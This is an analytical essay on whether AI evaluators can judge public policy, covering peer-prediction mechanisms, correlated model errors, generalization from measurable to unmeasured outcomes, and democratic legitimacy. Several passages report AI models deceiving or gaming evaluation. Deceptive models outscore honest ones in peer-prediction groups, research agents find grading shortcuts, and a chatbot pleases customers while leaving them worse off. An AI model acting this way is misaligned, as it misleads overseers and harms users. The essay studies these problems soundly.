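With a 7-billion-parameter expert, wrong answers tended to get higher peer-prediction scores. All the correlations are low partly because each answer is simply right or wrong. When the researchers averaged over whole subjects, the correlation for peer prediction was 0.50, but it ranged from about 0.8 in mathematics and biology to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Judging a policy or a public debate is probably more like the humanities than mathematics, so these results give little reason to expect the method to work for such judgments.

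Deceptive models can also win if there are enough of them. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, the deceptive models scored higher when they made up at least half the group. A much smaller expert was less affected. Another weakness described in the slides is the Iberian lynx problem, in which a model gains nothing by revealing something that no other model knows. A large and varied group should reduce both problems, but the slides describe such fixes as "more like heuristics than robust solutions".

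### Peer Elicitation Games

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, had one model propose answers and three others label each answer correct or incorrect. For each pair of judges, the method splits the questions into two halves and counts how often the judges gave each combination of labels. This produces a two-by-two table for each half, and the reward is the product of the tables' determinants:

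determinant = (both "correct" × both "incorrect") − (first "correct", second "incorrect" × first "incorrect", second "correct")

In the ministry's example, using shares instead of counts, the determinant for honest judges is 0.34 × 0.34 − 0.16 × 0.16 = 0.09. Judges who call everything good get 0, as under the multi-task rule. Judges who report length get 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so reporting an easily measured signal still scores higher than judging honestly.

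After each round, the judges adjust their labels to increase their reward, and a majority vote determines which answer to accept. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly on four standard tests.

| Test | Best other voting method | Best single judge beforehand | Peer Elicitation Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 88.6 | 90.4 | 91.8 |
| ARC-Challenge | 78.0 | 82.9 | 87.0 |
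| MMLU | 60.0 | 62.7 | 70.7 |
| GPQA | 18.1 | 17.4 | 22.5 |

On ARC-Challenge and MMLU, the gains are large over the other voting methods and smaller, though still useful, over the best single judge. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions with four options each, even the improved score is below the 25% expected from guessing. The models had only about 7 billion parameters each, and the method is limited to factual questions for now, according to the paper.

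### Markets that settle themselves

A betting market normally has to wait for an outcome. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed one that uses its last forecast instead. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and add their own. After each forecast, the market closes with a small probability. If *r* is the final forecast, *q* is a forecaster's own and *p* is the one just before it, the forecaster earns

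r × log(q / p) + (1 − r) × log((1 − q) / (1 − p))

Suppose the question is whether a new preschool program will raise college enrolment. You move the forecast from 50% to 60%. If the market closes at 70%, you earn 0.06, and if it closes at 40%, you lose 0.06.

The final forecaster has seen everyone else's forecasts and has some extra information, so their forecast serves as a rough substitute for the truth. Forecasters near the end could influence that forecast too easily, so the last few receive a flat fee instead of being scored. Nobody knows in advance who they will be, because the closing time is random. To score an average of 20 forecasters and pay 5 a flat fee, the organizer would set the chance of closing after each forecast at 1/25, or 4%.

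Because the market never pays out on an observed outcome, forecasters can directly predict what a policy would cause, whereas futarchy has to rely on conditional bets. But they have to trust that later forecasters will be honest and well informed. The proof assumes that all forecasters are rational, start from the same beliefs and have information that is independent given the true answer. If everyone repeats the same forecast, everyone earns zero, so agreeing to withhold information isn't attractive. The paper doesn't include an empirical test.

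### Are language models independent enough?

Running judges separately doesn't ensure that their errors are independent, because two models can learn the same mistake from the same text and repeat it in separate runs. Chen, Zhu and colleagues assume independent errors because their judges run separately. In their experiment, one judge was the same Qwen model that proposed the answers, and another was a DeepSeek model built on Qwen.

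Shared mistakes can raise a judge's score. Suppose two judges still read 80% of assessments correctly, but are now wrong about the same 20%. Because they always agree, the multi-task rule gives them 0.5 instead of 0.18. A third judge who makes no mistakes would agree with each of them only 80% of the time and score 0.3. Each judge may still do best by reporting honestly, but the ministry shouldn't choose a judge by highest score, and training on these scores could teach the most accurate judge to copy the others' errors.

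*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) estimated that ten copies of one model have the combined forecasting power of about 1.4 independent forecasters. A market of ten such agents was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single agent at 70.2%.

Models from different companies may still make correlated errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 models to make rough numerical estimates. Their average errors on each question had correlations of about 0.6 to 0.7 after adjusting for extreme values, and models from the same family were not detectably more alike than others.

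The forecasting figure probably overstates the problem. Two forecasters who always said 50% would have perfectly correlated errors, because both would be too low whenever an event happened and too high whenever it didn't. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) shows that estimates of excessive agreement between models can almost vanish, depending on what the analyst counts as independent. For example, models will fail together on hard questions even if they don't share any particular misconception.

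The ministry can measure shared mistakes directly if it has some assessments whose quality it already knows. Ideally, these would cover policies whose results emerged after the models' training ended. If two judges each misjudge 20% of these assessments and their errors are independent, both should misjudge the same assessment roughly 4% of the time. If they both misjudge the same 15%, the second judge adds little. The ministry could also mix these assessments in with the others as random checks.

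## Whether AI evaluators inherit the bias they are meant to correct

A ministry can check its AI judges only against assessments whose quality someone has managed to establish. A judge could pass all those checks and still undervalue whatever nobody has measured. The circularity objection turns this worry into an argument:

1. Developers and buyers use checkable signals to train AI evaluators, to choose between them and to decide which ones to keep.
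2. An evaluator produced this way gives too little weight to whatever those signals miss.
3. People will rely on such evaluators when they choose policies, take advice or decide what to read.
4. Their choices will therefore keep drifting toward what they can count.

Premise 1 is mostly true today and premise 3 is becoming true, but premise 2 is doubtful. Medical students learn from cases with a confirmed diagnosis, and many later do well with patients whose diagnosis nobody confirms. AI evaluators might also carry their skill to cases nobody can check.

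### Training, choosing and adopting

The bias could enter at any of the stages in premise 1, so fixing one stage would not be enough.

The clearest evidence about training comes from the simulated shop, where training on immediate ratings produced a chatbot that pleased its customers but left them worse off. But a model doesn't always inherit its raters' faults. The preference model that Sharma and colleagues tested did not noticeably favor disempowering answers, although users had tended to approve of them. This part of the objection would be wrong if an evaluator trained only on checkable cases judged other cases as well as an evaluator trained on the real outcomes of those other cases.

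Buyers then choose evaluators by benchmarks whose questions resolve soon, such as ForecastBench. These can mislead them, because in the measles forecasts the models that did best at two weeks tended to do worse at twenty. Agreement with people can also mislead buyers, since in Soumik's tests it could improve without reducing a judge's bias toward markdown. To refute this objection, someone would have to show that evaluators rank in much the same order on short-term and long-term questions across several fields.

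Officials may not act on an accurate evaluation if it is hard to defend. They can justify a program expected to raise test scores by four points much more easily than one expected to make children more curious. Clarke makes this point about AI in general. As AI systems improve the figures, people who think things are going well can cite them, while critics may have only a vague sense that something is wrong.

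Clarke's example is CompStat, a system that American police departments use to track crime and judge officers. In one year, New York's reported crime rate was down 80%, but officers said in interviews that the real fall was about 40%. The objection would be wrong on this point if agencies kept the evaluators with the best long-run records, even when their verdicts were hard to explain to an auditor. This is the least tested part of the objection, because the evidence so far is about people and statistics, not about agencies choosing between AI evaluators.

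### How a wider search can cancel out a better evaluator

Suppose a ministry is comparing proposals for preschools. Each has a measured value M, such as its effect on test scores, and an unmeasured value U, such as its effect on curiosity and friendships. Both follow a normal distribution with variance 1, and their correlation is *r*. The evaluator gives each proposal a score of

M + wU

where *w* is the weight it gives to unmeasured value. The ministry picks the proposal with the highest score. On average, that proposal's unmeasured value is

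expected U = i × (r + w) / √(1 + w² + 2rw)

The fraction is the correlation between U and the score. The number *i* is how many standard deviations the top score lies above the average, which is about 1.54 for 10 proposals and 2.51 for 100.

Let *r* be −0.5, because hours spent preparing for tests leave less time for play. The table shows the expected U of the winning proposal, where zero is what the ministry would get by choosing at random.

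| Weight *w* | 10 proposals | 100 proposals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.77 | −1.25 |
| 0.25 | −0.43 | −0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | +0.43 | +0.70 |

An official who ranks ten proposals by test scores alone loses 0.77 standard deviations of unmeasured value. An AI evaluator with a weight of 0.25 would cut that loss to 0.43. But AI also makes it easy to write and compare more proposals, and with 100 of them the loss rises to 0.70. With a little over 200, the AI evaluator loses more unmeasured value than the official did with ten.

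A wider search helps once *w* exceeds 0.5. In general, the choice raises U if *w* is greater than −*r* and lowers it if *w* is smaller. More proposals make the gain or loss larger but don't change its direction. Random errors in the evaluator's estimate of U would shrink the effect but not reverse it.

The ministry isn't necessarily worse off overall in this model, because measured value counts too. With 100 proposals, replacing the official with the AI evaluator raises the winner's expected M from 1.54 to 2.43. With the AI evaluator, increasing the number of proposals from 10 to 100 lowers overall value only if a unit of U is worth more than 3.5 units of M.

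The objection is also much weaker if *r* is zero or positive, since any positive weight on U is then enough to raise U. Many good qualities do occur together. But *r* may fall once proposal writers learn what the evaluator rewards, as Campbell's law predicts.

### Beating what people do now

A biased AI evaluator is still worth using if it does better than the officials, committees and spreadsheets it replaces, which often give unmeasured value no weight. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made a similar point in a comment on Clarke's essay, which criticized biased predictive policing software. Shah was not sure that people would, on reflection, prefer more crime, higher costs and purely human bias to less crime, lower costs and a biased algorithm.

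Clarke accepted this but added that using an algorithm today can entrench that algorithm or set a precedent for more powerful ones. In the preschool model, the AI evaluator clearly outperforms the official if both evaluate the same ten proposals. A ministry that wants this benefit without the risk could have AI score the shortlist the ministry would have had anyway, and widen the search only when it has some evidence about *w*.

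The human standard against which AI evaluators are judged can also decline. Clarke expects that if AI systems did most of the work of doctors, lawyers and managers, societies would close many of the schools that train people for it. If a ministry stopped training its own analysts, it would gradually be comparing its AI evaluator with less experienced people, and the evaluator could keep outperforming them without improving.

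### From easy cases to hard ones

*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) reviews conflicting results on whether training on easy cases improves performance on hard ones. In a 2024 study by Hase and colleagues, models trained on easy questions did almost as well on hard ones as models trained on hard questions. Sun and colleagues found that reward models could generalize from easy questions to hard ones even when the models answering the questions did not, which is encouraging for AI evaluators. Others found that training on hard questions worked better.

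Kordi and colleagues suspected that human ideas of difficulty were part of the problem. They took the results of thousands of language models on six sets of questions and estimated each question's difficulty, β, and each model's ability, θ, from

P(correct answer) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

They then sorted each set into ten groups by difficulty, trained models on one group at a time and tested them on the rest. Training helped most with groups of similar difficulty. The benefit shrank as the gap in difficulty widened, and sometimes the trained model did worse than before training.

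The difficulty estimates were only weakly related to human measures such as school grade or expert ratings. A case that seems to people only slightly harder than the training examples may therefore be much harder for a model. All of these questions had correct answers, though, and judging a twenty-year policy may differ from answering a hard exam question in more ways than difficulty.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

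*Weak-to-strong generalization* comes closer to the evaluator's problem, because the training labels themselves are unreliable. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes the standard experiment, which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2023:

1. Train a small model on correct answers. This is the weak teacher.
2. Have the teacher label new examples, mistakes included, and train a larger model on those labels.
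3. Train another copy of the larger model on correct answers, to find out how well it could have done.

The result is the *performance gap recovered*:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (best possible − teacher)

If the teacher gets 60% right, the student 75% and the model trained on correct answers 80%, the PGR is 0.75. A student that copied all its teacher's answers, including the mistakes, would have a PGR of zero. Students often have a PGR above zero, so a model can become more accurate than the labels it learned from. This counts against the strictest reading of premise 2.

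*Trust Functions* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that students still tend to fall short of models trained on correct answers. It adds that a teacher's confident mistakes do far more damage when the new examples differ from the old ones. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), the student did worse than its teacher on 11 of 19 kinds of corrupted images. An evaluator trained on quick, countable results would also face unfamiliar cases when asked about slow, uncounted ones.

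In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report a newer result that at first looks much more impressive. They set nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents to work on the problem. On a set of chatbot answers labeled by preference, two of the researchers had reached a PGR of 0.23 after seven days of tuning four existing methods. The agents reached 0.97 within five days and cost about $18,000.

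Wen and colleagues tried two of the agents' methods on other tasks. The best one also worked for checking mathematics and code, while the other worked only for mathematics. They then applied a third method, which had scored 0.78, to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The gain was half a point, which was within the margin of noise. They suspect they drew out the model's knowledge poorly and that a richer method might do better.

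The agents also had help that a policy evaluator lacks. They could submit predictions as often as they liked to a program that held the correct labels and returned a score. On the mathematics and coding tasks, they found shortcuts unrelated to learning from a weak teacher, such as choosing the most common answer to a problem because it is often right. Without the correct labels, nobody could have told the good methods from the bad. The experiment shows that AI can find ways to overcome a weak teacher's limits when someone can check the results, but not how to choose a method when nobody can.

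### From checkable answers to open-ended ones

Developers can also train a model on checkable problems and see whether it improves at conversation. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) did this with a small Qwen model in *Where and What to Reward?*. They trained one version on competition mathematics, rewarding each correct answer, and another on open-ended requests, using a reward model to score its replies. Each version trained on 5,000 prompts.

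| | Mathematics (MATH500) | Conversation (AlpacaEval) | Conversation (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.6 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Trained on checkable mathematics | 79.8 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Trained on open-ended requests | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

On one conversation test, training on mathematics produced 45% as much improvement as training on open-ended requests, and on the other it produced 71% as much. More checkable data didn't close the gap, as even another model trained on 46 times as many questions with known answers scored only 30.3 on AlpacaEval.

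Training in the other direction worked better. The model that practiced conversation never saw a correct answer, yet it was almost as good at mathematics as the model that practiced mathematics. If this holds for evaluators, developers should include examples without an answer key in training, even though the scores for those examples are less reliable.

However, another language model judged the conversation tests, so the study shows only that a reward model's preferences carry over to an LLM judge's, and both may miss the same flaws. The gap remained after controlling for length and formatting, so these do not fully explain it. Another limitation is that Yin and colleagues tested how well models answer, not how well they evaluate.

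### Different mistakes and wide reading

Combining evaluators that err in different ways helps when their errors are random. In the preschool model, though, the average of several scores has the average of their weights, so averaging five evaluators with weights between 0.1 and 0.4 will still select proposals with below-average U. A ministry could do better by using the evaluator with the highest weight, but it would need to know U for some proposals to identify that evaluator. Agreement between evaluators isn't enough to identify it, because they may all be using the same easily measured signals.

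The remaining reply is that language models have already learned from a vast amount of human writing about things nobody measures, such as novels, diaries and letters that describe what makes a childhood happy or a friendship last. A model may therefore have some grasp of curiosity even if its training never included a score for it, and developers may only need to draw this knowledge out.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method for drawing out what a model already knows without human labels, by searching for a set of answers that the model finds consistent. It also tested a case where the method should fail. The researchers arbitrarily defined good poems as those that mention the sun, but asked the model only to pick the better poem. The model did no better than guessing, because nothing in its training data connected quality with the sun. Curiosity and friendship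 are much more familiar ideas, so this result doesn't show that the method would fail for them, but it does mean that an evaluator can't guess a community's unusual values.

A more prominent idea can also displace a familiar one. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested methods that use no labels and methods that train only on easy examples. In one test, the model had to judge whether public statements by politicians and others were true. The statements also leaned left or right, regardless of whether they were true. Most of the methods picked up the political leaning even when the model was prompted to judge truth.

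They also tested methods on mostly correct examples, and on a mixture of mathematics and political value judgments. A good method should be confident about the mathematics and unsure about the values. All existing methods did significantly worse on data with these difficulties than on data without them. Combining several predictors or mixing the two approaches sometimes helped, but not reliably.

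These tests used Llama 3.1 models that had to answer without reasoning first, so newer systems may do better. However, the results suggest that training on a wide range of text isn't enough to prevent the bias. An evaluator may have relevant knowledge about curiosity but still rank programs by test scores, because test scores dominate what people write about schools.

### The dispute over Christiano's argument

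Christiano argued in 2019 that machine learning favors easily measured goals, and several of his critics' replies overlap. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* describes how the mathematician George Dantzig planned his diet with a fast optimization method he had invented in the late 1940s. The computer's first menu included 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig removed vinegar as an option, but the next menu had 200 bouillon cubes a day, and he eventually settled for a common-sense diet.

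The essay argues that people try a new tool on everything, notice where it fails and stop using it there. It also questions whether difficulty of measurement matters more than other limits on machine learning, such as the need for large datasets, and reports no particular sign of the predicted trend by the end of the 2010s.

Dantzig, however, could see that the menu was absurd before eating any of it. A preschool program that raises test scores but makes children slightly less curious will look fine for years. His story is reassuring about bad advice that people can recognize, but the measurement gap consists of cases where people can't tell that the advice is bad.

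Another critic argued that any AI capable of planning over years would understand the world well enough to follow vague instructions. Developers could train it to follow many kinds of instructions on short tasks, and it would then follow them on long ones, with no special preference for measurable goals. Christiano replied that the AI might instead learn to do whatever the person giving the instructions would rate highly. Doing so would earn at least as much reward in training, and it would differ from following the instructions only when the rater is mistaken.

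The critic also distinguished between feedback that is easy enough to collect for training and feedback that takes more effort to collect but can be used to judge a finished system. Thousands of researchers could spend years studying the effects of an important AI system. If developers never trained the system on those findings, it would have had no practice at gaming them. Christiano expected a smaller difference between the two kinds of feedback than the critic did, because developers could probably collect 10,000 historical examples of one-year plans and would look for training methods that also did well when the finished system was judged.

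Christiano thought it plausible that AI could learn to work over longer periods than it had trained on, but he doubted that this would imply it could also generalize from measurable outcomes to unmeasurable ones. An evaluator might predict college enrolment twenty years ahead very well and still be poor at judging whether graduates live well. Christiano was uncertain about generalization, and put the chance of AI generalizing as intended, if people really try, at no less than 25 to 50% and no more than 50 to 75%.

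### When the only check is more argument

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers the same difficulty in an essay on using AI for AI safety research, where he sorts fields by how people evaluate work in them. In fields he calls "number go up", people can judge whether work succeeded by a single number. In ordinary science, researchers have to interpret results and decide which experiments matter, but they can keep correcting their mistakes through experiments and mathematics. In philosophy, futurism and some political debates, people can only think and argue, and they never see the answer.

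Carlsmith considers the human record strong in science but fairly weak in fields of pure argument, where disagreements persist. An AI evaluator of philosophical work therefore has no reliable human verdicts to learn from. Policy involves both kinds of question. Whether preschool raises college enrolment is a scientific question that takes years to answer, while how much a happy childhood is worth relative to a higher income is closer to a philosophical one.

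He finds some reassurance in commercial incentives. Companies also want AI that can judge product designs and business strategies, so they will spend heavily on evaluating work that has no simple score. They will presumably work hardest on judgments that eventually affect profits, so public programs would benefit less.

Carlsmith also separates evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it. A ministry that can't tell whether a verdict is right can still run experiments on how the evaluator's behavior changes as it moves from cases that are easy to check to cases that are hard to check. He would use AI to run many of these experiments, since people can evaluate experimental work relatively well.

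### A test with old programs

A ministry could run one such experiment without waiting twenty years by using programs that began twenty years ago. Evaluators would see only the early data and predict the long-run results. The test needs programs that assigned places at random and whose long-run effects nobody has yet calculated. This rules out the Boston preschools and Moving to Opportunity, because their results are in current models' training data and the models might recognize the programs even under false names. A statistical agency could find old admission lotteries and link the applicants to tax, education and health records only after the evaluators had made their predictions.

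The test would work as follows:

1. Freeze each evaluator and disconnect it from the web.
2. Give it the file that an official would have had two or three years into the program, including the design, the costs, the early results and any interviews with staff and families.
3. Ask for a range for the program's long-run effect on several outcomes, and a score for the program as a whole.
4. Collect answers from experienced officials who see the same file, and from a simple rule that ranks programs by their early test scores.
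5. Store all the answers where nobody can change them, then link the records and score everyone.

Comparing the evaluator with the officials and the simple rule shows whether it beats present practice. The results can also reveal a bias toward early measures. Let M be a program's early effect on test scores and U its long-run effect on something the early data left out, both in standard deviations. Regression then fits the evaluator's scores to

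score = a × M + b × U + error

and b/a is an estimate of *w*. The correlation between M and U across programs is an estimate of *r*. Suppose *a* is 0.8, *b* is 0.3 and *r* is −0.2. Then *w* is about 0.38, which is greater than 0.2, so a wider search with this evaluator should raise U. If *b* were 0.1, *w* would be about 0.13 and a wider search would lower it.

These estimates need many programs. With 30, the margin of error on a correlation near zero is about ±0.36, and with 100 it is about ±0.20. One ministry is unlikely to have that many, so several countries would have to pool programs in education, housing and job training. The long-run effects are also estimates, and random error in them pulls *b* toward zero, so without a correction the test would make the evaluator look more biased than it is.

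Old records mostly contain things that someone chose to count, such as enrolment, earnings and arrests. The test could refute the objection for outcomes that arrive late, but not for those that nobody recorded. Researchers could go further by interviewing a random sample of former applicants, now adults, about their friendships, interests and satisfaction with their lives, without telling developers in advance which of these topics they would ask about. A good result would show that the evaluator's skill extends beyond the usual statistics, though interviews are only a proxy for how well someone's life has gone.

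Each set of long-run results can serve as a clean test only once. If developers train on the results, or keep submitting new versions until one scores well, the results become another checkable signal that evaluators are fitted to. The agency would need to hold some programs in reserve and link their records in later years, to test evaluators that don't yet exist.

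## Who may act on an AI evaluation of public policy

If an AI evaluator clearly beats experienced officials in the test on old programs, the ministry has good reason to believe its verdicts, but not yet a reason to make them binding. A doctor may know which operation a patient needs, but the right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2009) points out that most people never consented to the government that rules them, so political authority needs some other basis. He asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" and calls it the "expert/boss fallacy" to assume that knowledge supplies that basis.

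### From adviser to decider

How much this matters depends on what the ministry does with the verdict.

| Role of the AI | Who can contest the verdict | Who answers for an error |
|---|---|---|
| One adviser among several | The minister and the other advisers | The minister |
| Author of a published official score | Outside analysts, journalists and affected groups, if they can see the method | The agency for the score, the minister for acting on it |
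| Trigger, so that funding stops below a set score | Anyone with a right of appeal before the cut takes effect | The legislators who wrote the rule and the agency that runs the evaluator |
| Decider | A court, or a legislature that can withdraw the AI's authority | Nobody, unless the law names someone |

Governments mostly use AI in the first of these roles, if they use it to evaluate policy at all. But a published score can become a trigger without anyone deciding that it should. Porter's history of cost-benefit analysis suggests that officials use numbers to protect themselves when outsiders distrust them, and a minister may not dare to fund a program with a bad official score.

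### Does being right give anyone authority?

*Legitimacy* is what a public decision procedure needs to rule people rightfully. Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, divides theories of legitimacy into three groups. Pure instrumentalists judge a procedure only by its results, so for them a more accurate evaluator has a stronger claim to decide. Pure proceduralists care about how people reach a decision, for example whether those affected can understand it and contribute. Danaher favors a mixture, because looking only at results could justify cruelty to a witness if it made the verdict more accurate, and looking only at procedure could justify a respectful process that reliably leads to bad decisions.

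According to the instrumental argument for rule by experts, some political outcomes are better than others, some people know better than the rest how to reach them, and a procedure is more legitimate if it produces better outcomes more often. The people with this knowledge should therefore decide. If we replace the experts with an AI evaluator, the same argument supports letting it decide policy.

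Estlund accepts that some people know better than others but denies that this entitles them to rule. He argues that a justification for coercing people must be acceptable to every *qualified* point of view. Many mistaken views are qualified, but the view that one's own race should rule the others is not. Even if the pope really knew God's will, nobody could use Catholic doctrine to justify coercing atheists. This is a *public-reason* view, which holds that citizens owe each other reasons that all reasonable people can accept. It implies that a citizen who reasonably doubts an AI evaluator's accuracy can object to its rule even if the evaluator is accurate.

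In Bet On It's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, the economist Bryan Caplan discusses the philosopher Jason Brennan's defense of rule by the well-informed. Brennan agrees that expertise doesn't by itself entitle anyone to power. But he argues that uninformed and irrational voters have no right to power over others either, so rule by the well-informed is at least less unjust than universal suffrage. This weakens the case for universal suffrage, but it doesn't show that any particular expert, human or AI, should be given power.

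Accuracy does matter in Estlund's theory. Flipping a coin would treat all citizens equally, but hardly anyone would feel bound by laws made that way. He compares democracy to a jury trial. A jailer shouldn't free a convicted prisoner whom he privately believes innocent, because trials have a decent tendency to get the answer right and people of very different views can accept them. Democracy similarly has to do better than chance and be the most accurate of the generally acceptable procedures, even if a procedure that isn't generally acceptable would be more accurate.

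If an AI evaluator built a public record that people across the political spectrum trusted, a legislature could use it to make more accurate decisions without becoming less acceptable to them. But *Authority and Expertise* argues that obeying an expert is justified only if it makes up for your own unreliability without creating very similar problems. A ministry that can't tell good policies from bad ones may be no better at judging evaluators.

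### An accurate evaluator that can't explain itself

Suppose the evaluator that outperformed the officials gives a preschool program a very low score, and nobody, including its developers, can work out why. The evaluator can generate reasons if asked, but they may not be the real ones. Marioriyad and colleagues found that the AI judges they tested seldom mentioned the labels that had affected their judgments. Should the ministry close the program?

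A pure instrumentalist would close the program if it resembles the programs in the test. For Estlund, much depends on whether parents could reasonably reject the evaluator's record, and parents who have seen only a score probably could.

Danaher's objection concerns understanding, and it has two premises:

1. Legitimate decision procedures must allow people to take part in them and understand them.
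2. Growing reliance on algorithms limits how far people can do either.

This reliance therefore threatens legitimacy. Danaher calls this the threat of *algocracy*, meaning government organized around algorithms that structure and limit what people can do within it. Even if parents know that the evaluator usually gets good results, they must also be able to examine and criticize the factors behind its verdict, though not every technical detail.

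Danaher says such systems can bring large benefits and may be less biased than officials, so he does not conclude that governments should give them up. He also doubts that having people review the verdicts would solve the problem, because only specialists could do it and the public would end up deferring to them. Pairing each citizen with an AI assistant might not help either. When mixed teams of people and computers played the best chess, top players could be at a disadvantage on those teams because they were too inclined to overrule the computer.

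*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025) replies that opacity undermines a government's legitimacy because it leads to violations of the public's rights and of duties owed to the public, not because it is wrong in itself. The paper adds that an algorithm doesn't seem to have such duties in the relevant sense. That may be true, but the officials who choose to follow the evaluator do have them, so the point doesn't help the ministry much.

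Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, asks three things about any use of power: whether it serves a justified end, whether people exercise it in the right way, and whether they have the right to exercise it. The accuracy of an AI evaluation bears mainly on the first. Citizens also need to be able to check the other two, so those who govern owe an explanation to the whole political community, not just to the people a decision affects.

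The standard objection is that most patients would choose a more effective treatment over one that doctors can explain. Lazar thinks medicine is a special case. Trials can verify that the treatment works, and patients usually have good reason to trust their doctors, whose interests match theirs. These conditions often don't hold when governments use algorithms. The test on old programs would provide some of that verification, but a ministry looking for savings doesn't share the parents' interests.

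Lazar's demand is easier to meet than it sounds, because it doesn't require anyone to understand the inside of the model. The ministry could publish the evidence the evaluator received, show how the score changes when one fact changes, and name the officials who chose the outcomes and authorized the evaluator's use. But in Lazar's comparison, a person who lives by an astrologer's advice and happens to do well is less self-determining than someone who makes the same choices and understands why they are right. The same is true of a community that follows verdicts it can't understand, even if the ministry discloses all of this.

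The ministry also has options between closing the program and ignoring the low score. It could respond with a randomized trial, which would give parents evidence they can examine. The case for acting on an unexplained score is much stronger when the action is easy to reverse.

### Choosing what counts

People would still disagree about policy even if they had perfect forecasts. The HOPE VI housing program raised the later earnings of children but not those of the adults already living in the housing. Whether the program succeeded depends on whose gains count, and a more accurate AI evaluator can't settle that.

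Some of these choices look technical. Suppose a program produces $100 of benefits in twenty years for every $40 it costs today. Economists convert later benefits into today's money with a discount rate *d*:

present value = 100 / (1 + d)²⁰

With the same forecast, the program passes at a discount rate of 3%, which makes its benefits worth $55, and fails at 7%, which makes them worth $26. The rate depends partly on facts, such as what else the money could earn, and partly on how much weight we give to people in the future.

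Under futarchy, elected representatives would decide what to value and a betting market would predict which policies achieve it. An AI forecaster could take the market's place. Separating values from predictions does some good, because people with different values can use the same forecasts, and an official who dislikes a program can't hide that dislike behind a pessimistic prediction.

But values and predictions are hard to separate. Someone has to turn "welfare" into a formula, which means choosing a discount rate, a value for a year of life and a way to treat anything nobody measures. Legislators would probably leave most of these choices to specialists. Lazar notes that designing such systems involves countless small value judgments, which people miss if they look only at the output. Voters may also not know which weights they want until they see what those weights lead to.

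*The AI Superforecasters Are Here* suggests a more modest role for AI. When a user asks how to vote, the AI would describe what the country might look like under each candidate and discuss with the user which is better, so nobody has to supply a formula for comparing outcomes in advance. The designers still influence the answer by choosing which consequences the AI describes, so it would be sensible to ask more than one company's system.

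### A secret fraud model in the Netherlands

Courts have already had to decide how much a government must reveal about an algorithm. In one case, the Dutch government had used a system called SyRI to look for benefit, allowance and tax fraud. SyRI linked records from up to 17 categories of personal data and gave points for each risk indicator. People whose points passed a cut-off could become the subject of a risk report after a human check. The government didn't have to tell them about the report, which could stay on file for two years.

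The government said SyRI was a simple decision tree but kept the model secret so that people couldn't adjust their behavior to avoid detection. The Hague District Court (2020) found that it could not assess this description. It accepted that fraud was a serious enough problem to justify some intrusion, and that risk profiles aren't unlawful in themselves. But it ruled that the SyRI legislation violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, because the use of SyRI was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable". The human check didn't change this conclusion, because how officials made the final selection was also secret.

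The court refused to order the government to disclose the models it had used, and indicated that other legal safeguards might have made up for the secrecy, so the judgment did not ban secret models outright. The court also did not rule on whether SyRI was accurate, so the case does not directly address an evaluator that is accurate but unexplained.

It also concerned suspicion of individuals. A ministry that evaluates a preschool program from anonymous statistics would not usually intrude on anyone's private life, so parents probably could not bring the same claim. European data protection law generally bans fully automated decisions with serious effects on a person, with some exceptions, but this ban also protects individuals. People who think an AI has misjudged a whole policy may have to rely on politics instead.

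### England's exam grades

In March 2020 the British government closed schools because of the pandemic and cancelled the summer exams. England's exam regulator, Ofqual, calculated grades with a statistical model. The model combined teachers' predicted grades and student rankings with past results, including those of earlier students at the same school. One aim was to keep grades broadly in line with previous years.

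Students received their A-level results, which decide university places, on 13 August 2020. The model had downgraded nearly 40% of those results, according to The Independent's *‘Worst-case scenario’*. Protests followed, and on 17 August the government announced in *GCSE and A level students to receive centre assessment grades* (2020) that students would get the grade their school had submitted, or the calculated grade if it was higher. The education secretary said there was more unfairness than an appeals process could reasonably resolve.

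The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021) found that England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had used different grading models and that all four lost the public's confidence. The regulators had checked whether gaps between richer and poorer students would widen, and the gaps did not widen. Many people still believed that the grades disadvantaged poorer students, and according to the review, this belief was a key cause of the anger. The regulators had mostly tested results for groups and did little to examine individual grades before releasing them.

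Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, told members of parliament that the fundamental mistake was to believe the public would ever accept the system. Research Live's *Using statistical models for exam results ‘impossible task', says Ofqual chair* reports his view that a better algorithm would not have made the outcomes much more acceptable. He may be right, but this case can't prove it, because the grades people rejected were often doubtful as well as unexplained. The available data were a poor guide to how an individual student would have done in an exam.

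People would probably react less strongly to an evaluation of a whole policy, because it doesn't grade individual students. But a policy with a good average effect may still leave some people much worse off, and an agency that publishes only the average is likely to discover their objections afterwards, as the exam regulators did.

### What people accept from AI

Luettgau and colleagues found that people readily take private advice from AI. People are free to ignore that advice, so the finding is weak evidence about whether they would accept an AI verdict that a government imposed on them.

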